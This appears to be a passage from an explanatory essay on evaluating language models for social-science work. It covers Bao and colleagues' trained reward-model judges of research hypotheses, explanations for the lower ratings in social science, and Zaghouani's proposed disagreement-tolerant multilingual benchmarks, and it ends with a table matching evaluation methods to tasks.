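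Bao and colleagues then trained a judge of their own, known as a reward model. They gave an open model, Qwen3-14B, pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis a score s, and the probability that the scientist prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' choices. On new pairs in social science, the trained judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher 64 percent of the time for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Overall, the trained judges beat the strongest existing ones by up to 27 percent, and by 14 percentage points on average.

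Those figures are also slightly above the 61 percent agreement that Bao and colleagues calculated between reviewers of conference papers. The comparison favors the model, because the reviewers worked independently on whole papers, whereas the model's prompt includes the hypotheses of the scientist whose ratings it has to predict. Scientists tended to rate ideas like their own as more probable and feasible but less novel, so the model might do fairly well just by measuring how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own. Even so, training on expert ratings clearly helped, and researchers in other fields could try the same approach.

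### Does pluralism explain the low ratings in social science?

AI-generated hypotheses got their lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability in social science, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that theoretical pluralism, rather than weaker model ability, may be the cause. Social scientists often explain the same event with competing theories, so a hypothesis can be sound within one theory and still look wrong to a scientist who uses another.

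In one of their examples, the researchers predicted that changing the politics of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility to the other party, because it comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing content would reduce the hostility. A scientist who explains partisanship by identity would find GPT-4o's prediction improbable, but one who emphasises contact between groups might not.

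Bao and colleagues checked two other explanations:

- **Models may have read too little social science.** They looked for short word sequences from 100 papers per field in a sample of about 10 billion tokens of training text. Sequences from the social science papers were more common there than those from biology or chemistry.
- **Models may propose obvious ideas about human behaviour.** Obvious ideas should seem likely to be true, but social scientists gave the AI hypotheses the lowest probability ratings of any field.

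The check on obvious ideas is fairly convincing. The check on training text is weaker because, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge, social scientists use many everyday phrases. The words "social" and "class" can appear constantly in a model's training text without the model learning much about theories of class.

The checks also don't rule out the simplest alternative, that models really are worse at social science. That would explain why all three ratings were lower. Pluralism explains the low probability ratings well but the low novelty ratings less well, because an idea from a rival school should seem less familiar to the rater. In the study's data, ideas that resembled the scientist's less got higher novelty ratings.

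Social scientists may also be harsher graders. Bao and colleagues haven't shown that a score of 5 means the same in sociology as in chemistry. Every rater also knew that the ideas came from AI. Bao and colleagues describe pluralism as an interpretation rather than a precise finding, which seems right.

A better test would be to send each hypothesis, without revealing its origin, to several social scientists from different schools. If pluralism is the cause, many hypotheses should get high ratings from some schools and low ratings from others. If the ideas are weak, nearly everyone should rate them low. The existing data can't distinguish between these explanations, because scientists rated only hypotheses about their own papers.

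### Tests designed for several answers

Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, proposes tests designed to allow for disagreement. Their questions would have several defensible answers, and the scoring would reward suitable uncertainty. Local experts would write the questions in the language being tested instead of translating them from English. The categories would come from established theories, and the texts would be ones that researchers study, such as parliamentary debates and interview transcripts.

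These are good principles, and writing in the original language would avoid problems like the translation of Cohen's *'ar* as "damages". The proposed measurements are harder to defend as tests of interpretation. One compares a model's answers about values with those of a country's population in the World Values Survey. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction. If the population splits 60 to 40, a model that answers 60/40 scores 0 and one that answers 99/1 scores 1.18.

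Zaghouani suggests a provisional limit of 0.1, to be adjusted after pilot studies. A model that answered 40/60 would score 0.08 and pass, even though it favored the minority's answer. A model that always gave the majority's answer would fail badly, so the measure evidently does not simply test agreement with the majority.

It measures how closely a model's answers resemble a population's, which is different from measuring whether the model can explain those answers. A historian can explain why the sheikh felt bound by a trade pact without sharing his values, while a neighbour who shares them might be unable to explain why he felt bound. If 5 percent of people hold a view, a model scores best by giving it 5 percent, however good the arguments for it are. Zaghouani also acknowledges that the way questions are presented can change the results of such surveys.

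The distance would be more informative if people and models had read the same texts. In a hypothetical example from Zaghouani, a model finds the theme of immigrants as an "economic burden" in Arabic articles more often than Arabic-speaking annotators do. That would be evidence of a skewed reading and a reason not to use the model to compare countries, but it wouldn't show whether the model could defend its reading of any one article.

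Another proposal needs no reference answer. The tester adds an irrelevant hint to the prompt, such as a suggested label, and checks whether the model changes its answer. Zaghouani would require at least 90 percent of answers to stay the same. This seems a good test for interpretive work, because an interpretation that changes with an irrelevant hint probably wasn't based on the evidence. A model that never changes its answer would also pass, so the tester should combine this with the earlier check of revealing that the French kept the sheep.

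Zaghouani hasn't tested the framework on a large scale, and none of its measurements directly rewards a well-argued minority reading.

### Which method suits which task?

| Task | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Sort texts into defined categories | Answer key from several coders, with alpha | Read the disagreements before rewriting the instructions |
| Predict how a group will take a remark | Distance from the group's actual answers | Use enough people per item |
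| Check quotations, dates and counter-evidence in an essay | Yes-or-no rubric, with a model judge | Have people re-mark a sample, and report agreement for each criterion |
| Judge the quality of an argument | Blind comparison by several experts | Include experts who favour different conclusions |
| Eliminate very weak models | Model judge | Check that it doesn't punish sound inference |

Grading a long interpretive essay requires more than one of these methods. A model judge could check the quotations and dates in every essay, while experts compare the arguments in a smaller sample. If the experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the benchmark should publish their separate marks, because an average of 1, 7 and 8 would not reflect any expert's judgment.
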